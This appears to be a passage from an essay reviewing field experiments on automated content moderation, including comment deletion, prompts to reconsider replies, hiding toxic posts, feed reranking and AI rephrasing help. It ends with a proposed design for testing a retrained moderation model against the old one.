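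Precedents work well for a rule that develops through hard cases, provided the platform has staff to maintain the library of cases. They work less well when the principle changes suddenly. If a platform decided to stop enforcing manners and protect only equal standing, moderators would have to find and relabel thousands of cases, whereas with a prompt they could write the change in a paragraph.

The approaches also work well together. A platform can edit the prompt on the day a rule changes, collect the posts the model then gets wrong, and use them later as precedents or training examples.

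A model's judgment of the birthday message to "you old dyke" depends less on whether the model was prompted or retrained than on the information it receives. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models each post alone. Meta's example prompt also includes the account's name, its bio and a recent post. That information gives a model some chance of identifying who is speaking, and a platform could test how much it helps before spending anything on retraining.

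## Whether moderation makes conversations more respectful

Moderation makes a conversation more respectful only if it changes what people write next, what they read or how they feel about taking part. Labels describe posts that have already been written, so a model could match its annotators' labels on every post and still leave people as rude to one another as before. The effect depends on what the platform does with the model's output and on how people react. When a platform removes an insult, the person who wrote it may calm down or may post it again with asterisks in place of some letters.

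Moderation can improve one outcome while worsening another. In two trials that hid toxic posts, participants saw much less abuse. Those in the first trial also wrote somewhat less of it, but those in the second became more anxious and depressed.

### Deleting comments

Platforms can't easily randomise removal, because some people's threats would then stay up for others to read. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied moderation without randomising it, using 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the United States. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if it scored above a higher one.

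Comments that score just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, but Facebook is much more likely to act on those just above it. The researchers compared what happened after comments on each side. They divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion, because user reports and other systems also lead to deletions. If crossing the threshold makes deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduces later violations by 0.1 on average, each deletion prevents about 0.2 violations.

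The table combines their estimates with the averages just below the deletion threshold. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | Later comments | Of those, hidden or deleted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads of up to 20 comments, just below the threshold | 27.7 | 1.5 | 5.4% |
| The same threads, with the estimated effect of deletion | 14.5 | 0.55 | 3.8% |
| First-time offenders over the next week, just below the threshold | 13 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
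| The same people, with the estimated effect of deletion | 8.4 | 0.11 | 1.3% |

Deletion made conversations much smaller, which explains a good part of the fall in violations. But the share of comments that broke the rules seems to have fallen too. Other people in the thread, whose comments Facebook had not deleted, also broke the rules less often. After four weeks, first-time offenders were commenting about as much as they would have without the deletion, but still broke the rules less often. In threads that already had more than 20 comments, deletion had no detectable effect.

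Hiding a comment had no detectable effect anywhere, although the same classifier scored those comments. No one could have predicted this difference by testing the classifier against labels, because the difference comes from the action Facebook took or the threshold for taking it.

The study is about incitement, so it doesn't show what effect deleting an insult such as "Only an idiot would vote for this" would have. It also measures only the combined effect of deletion and the warning, and only for borderline comments.

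### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a milder approach that Twitter tested in early 2021. When someone was about to post a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 people who had written such a reply either to get prompts or to get none.

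Over six weeks, people in the first group posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the second group. They didn't post fewer replies overall, so the prompts seem to have reduced abuse without discouraging people from taking part in conversations.

After seeing a prompt, people sent 69% of the replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers read 100 of the revisions and found that 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and three were more offensive. In 18 cases the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

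The same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies, so any disguised replies it missed would have been left out of the count. Disguises probably don't explain the result, though. People in the prompted group wrote about 1.9 replies each that qualified for a prompt. If they revised 22% of those, and 18% of the revisions were disguises, they posted about 0.08 disguised replies per person, while the count of offensive replies fell by 0.40 per person. Even if the classifier missed every disguise, four fifths of the fall would remain, unless people also learned to disguise later replies before any prompt appeared.

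The prompts also had small effects on other people. Of the replies that users outside the experiment sent to prompted tweets, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of replies to the control group's tweets. Those users had seen no prompt and had no particular reason to fool the classifier.

People were most likely to cancel or revise a reply the first time they saw the prompt, so a permanent prompt may have less effect than a six-week trial suggests.

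### Hiding toxic posts from readers

A browser extension can change what one person sees without the platform's cooperation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, and recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid anything that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective API. This removed about 7% of what those participants would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of what they did see by 73%.

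Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% of the average score on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no significant change on YouTube. The averages were already below 0.1, so the absolute change was small, but the result is still good evidence that reading abuse leads people to write more of it. The effect might be larger if a platform hid the same posts from everyone, because each participant's friends would also read and write less abuse.

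*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial on Facebook, X and Reddit, run in two waves in 2024 and 2025. The trial used Perspective API with a threshold of 0.33, and participants completed standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression at the start and again after six weeks.

Symptoms got worse in the group that had toxic posts hidden from their feeds. The combined score rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. Part of the control group had random posts hidden at a similar rate and showed no such effect, so hiding posts does not seem to explain the change by itself.

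The most likely explanation is that the filter also removed contact with people the participants cared about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends. The threshold was so low that a filter could easily hide a friendly message, such as "Happy birthday, you old dyke" sent from one friend to another.

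This is a single surprising result, based on 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropping out wasn't related to the treatment. The 2025 trial found no significant effect on well-being, but only about half its participants answered that survey. A filter on one person's screen is also unusual because her friends keep arguing where she can't see them. Deleting the posts for everyone might leave her feeling less left out. Even so, we can no longer assume that a less toxic feed is better for the person reading it.

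### Ranking for respect

Few studies ask people directly whether they expect respect. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) asked 460 American news readers in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, built mock comment sections for a political opinion piece and a restaurant guide, each with ten real comments. One version kept the order from the newspaper's site. The others showed the comments that Jigsaw's classifiers scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

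Readers then rated how confident they were that other commenters would treat them with respect. On the political article, the average was 1.75 for the original order and 2.07 for the curiosity ranking, on what appears to be a scale from 1 to 4. The paper calls this difference significant but prints a p-value of .38, which would not be significant. Judging by the averages and their spread, the correct value is probably .038. The constructiveness ranking fell short of significance (p = .08), and no ranking changed expected respect on the restaurant article, so the finding about respect depends on one ranking of one article.

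On the political article, readers expected fewer hostile replies with both the curiosity and constructiveness rankings. The study also has the advantage of relying on people to judge the outcome, rather than on the classifiers that chose the comments. But no participant wrote a comment or received a reply. Some readers found the constructive comments too long ("a little exhausting to read it all").

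Two larger trials changed people's real feeds and measured how they felt about political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a language model scored political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for violence. For a week, a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down some participants' feeds and added such posts to others'. The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 2.1 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among people who saw more. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

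The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, tested five ranking methods on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own party (Stray, Baker and colleagues, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

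One trial tested a method that moved up social media posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another that also moved down insults and attacks on identity. Only the second significantly reduced polarization on its own, although the difference between the two wasn't significant. Adding news from varied, reliable outlets worked about as well. The trial found no effect on empathy for political opponents or on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

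Warmth toward a party is only loosely related to respect. People can argue courteously with members of a party they dislike, or insult a member of one they like. Stray and colleagues also collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, which could show whether the new rankings changed how people treated each other.

### Help with the wording

A model can also suggest ways to reword a message before it is sent. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,574 people each chatted online with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly offered one person three ways to rephrase a message. A suggestion might restate the partner's point, acknowledge that the partner's view was legitimate, or be more polite. The person could send a suggestion, edit it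 or keep the original.

People accepted about two thirds of the offers. Afterwards, participants in the assisted chats rated the conversation as better and were more willing to respect opponents' views, and the benefit was clearest for the partner who had no assistant. Opinions about guns didn't change, as intended. A check of the topics found that the new wording hadn't changed what people were arguing about.

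This is the most direct evidence that an AI system can make a conversation feel more respectful, but it comes from strangers who had agreed to a single chat, and only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. It is also hard to tell how much of the respect came from the person who clicked on the suggestion and how much from the assistant. Perhaps that doesn't matter much to a partner who felt understood, but it might if the two people met later without the assistant.

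Having a model reply to a rude user in public looks less promising so far. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 28 paid workers each played the author of a controversial Reddit comment and talked to a model acting as moderator. The workers considered GPT-4's feedback specific and fair, particularly when its prompt told it to ask questions as a therapist would. It was much less successful at making them feel more respectful or cooperative, and people who only read the exchanges rated it even lower on both. Because the workers were playing a part, the study doesn't show how someone who was really angry would have answered. Today's models may also be more persuasive.

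### The cost in time and advertising

Hiding toxic posts can cost a platform money. In the 2025 trial, it reduced active time by 1.3 minutes a day on Facebook (9%) and 0.6 minutes on YouTube (7%). Twitter use didn't change significantly. Participants also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter. If toxicity makes people leave, as Jigsaw assumes, hiding it should increase use.

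Curiosity is one likely reason. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath. They may not have enjoyed the posts, since there were signs that people wanted more money to read similar ones in future if the post was hateful, though not if it was merely profane. A company that judges its moderation by time spent could therefore wrongly conclude that hateful posts benefit its users.

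Moderation doesn't always reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts lower in the feed. The methods in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Reordering a feed may reduce engagement less than removing posts from it, though the trials also differed in their participants and in the posts they targeted.

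### Results that can mislead

A community can become more polite on average without any member changing how they write. Suppose 100 members write ten comments each, and ten of them put an insult in three of their comments. The share of comments with insults is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If five of those ten members leave, it falls to 15 in 950, or 1.6%. The share can also fall when the victims leave. If the Roma resident gives up on the neighbourhood group after reading the post about the pool, the group no longer contains new insults aimed at her, or new comments from her calling someone a racist idiot.

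*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that participants in a large experiment with people's feeds shared fewer toxic posts, but more because they viewed fewer posts altogether than because they became less likely to share toxic ones.

Hostility can also move to other platforms. In the 2025 hiding trial, people spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day in total on the three filtered platforms, but 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites without the filter, mainly social media such as Reddit. The trial measured only the time spent on those websites, not what people read or wrote there. A platform that measures only its own comments would count such a shift in hostility as an improvement.

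The third problem is that the same classifier was used to intervene and to score the outcome. This matters more if people had a reason to evade it. Facebook had warned people whose comments it deleted and Twitter had prompted its users, so both groups might have switched to coded language that the classifiers missed. Participants in the hiding trial weren't trying to evade the classifier, because nobody had told them what the extension did and it never hid their own posts. Detoxify's bias against swearing still affects the result, since participants may only have sworn less.

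### A live test of retraining

These trials compared an intervention with a milder one or with none at all. None compared a retrained moderator with the version it replaced, and studies of retraining have mostly reported gains on test sets. Those gains can't be converted directly into effects on conversations, because the effect of deleting an extra thousand insults depends on which insults they were and who saw them removed.

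A platform could run the missing comparison between an old moderation model and a retrained one. This would raise fewer ethical problems than a trial comparing removal with no removal, because every community would still be moderated. A site with thousands of communities that has retrained its model to allow reclaimed slurs and catch polite hostility should randomly assign whole communities to the old or new model, because deleting one person's comment changes how others in the thread behave.

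Some communities would keep the old model and others would get the new one. A third group would keep the old model, with its threshold adjusted so that it removed as many posts as the new one. Without this third group, a change in strictness could be mistaken for better judgement. Notices, penalties and appeals would stay the same in all three groups.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| What people write | Annotators rate a random sample of comments, including removed ones, with the thread in view |
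| What people read | The same ratings, weighted by how many people saw each comment |
| What people feel | A survey of people who were members at the start, including those who have since left |
| Who stays | The share of each group's members who are still posting |
| Wrongful removals | Reviewers check a random sample of removals, and a sample of the posts on which the two models disagree |

The annotators and reviewers shouldn't know which model a community had, and neither model should score any of the outcomes. Some raters should belong to the groups the posts are about. For each group, the platform should publish the number of wrongful removals per 10,000 acceptable posts the group writes. If the new model reduced insults overall but removed more replies like the Roma resident's, an average across groups would hide the extra removals.

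The trial would have to last several months, because people get used to new features. Stray and colleagues, citing industry experience, say users take about three months to adjust.

It would also have to be large. Comments from the same community resemble each other, so the number of comments has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of rated comments per community and ρ is the correlation between comments in the same community. With 200 communities in each group, 200 rated comments from each and a ρ of 0.02, the 40,000 comments in a group carry as much information as about 8,000 independent ones. If 5% of comments are disrespectful under the old model, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. A 6% reduction like the one from Twitter's prompts would mean a fall from 5% to 4.7%. Detecting that would take about 2,000 communities in each group, though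 fewer if the analysis adjusted for how each community behaved beforehand.

Outside researchers could test part of this. Piccardi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* how to build an extension that reorders a feed as it loads, and they have published the code. The extension could apply the old model's decisions to some volunteers' feeds and the new model's to others', then researchers could compare what the volunteers write and how they feel. This wouldn't show how deleting a comment affects the rest of a thread, because everyone else would still see the comment.
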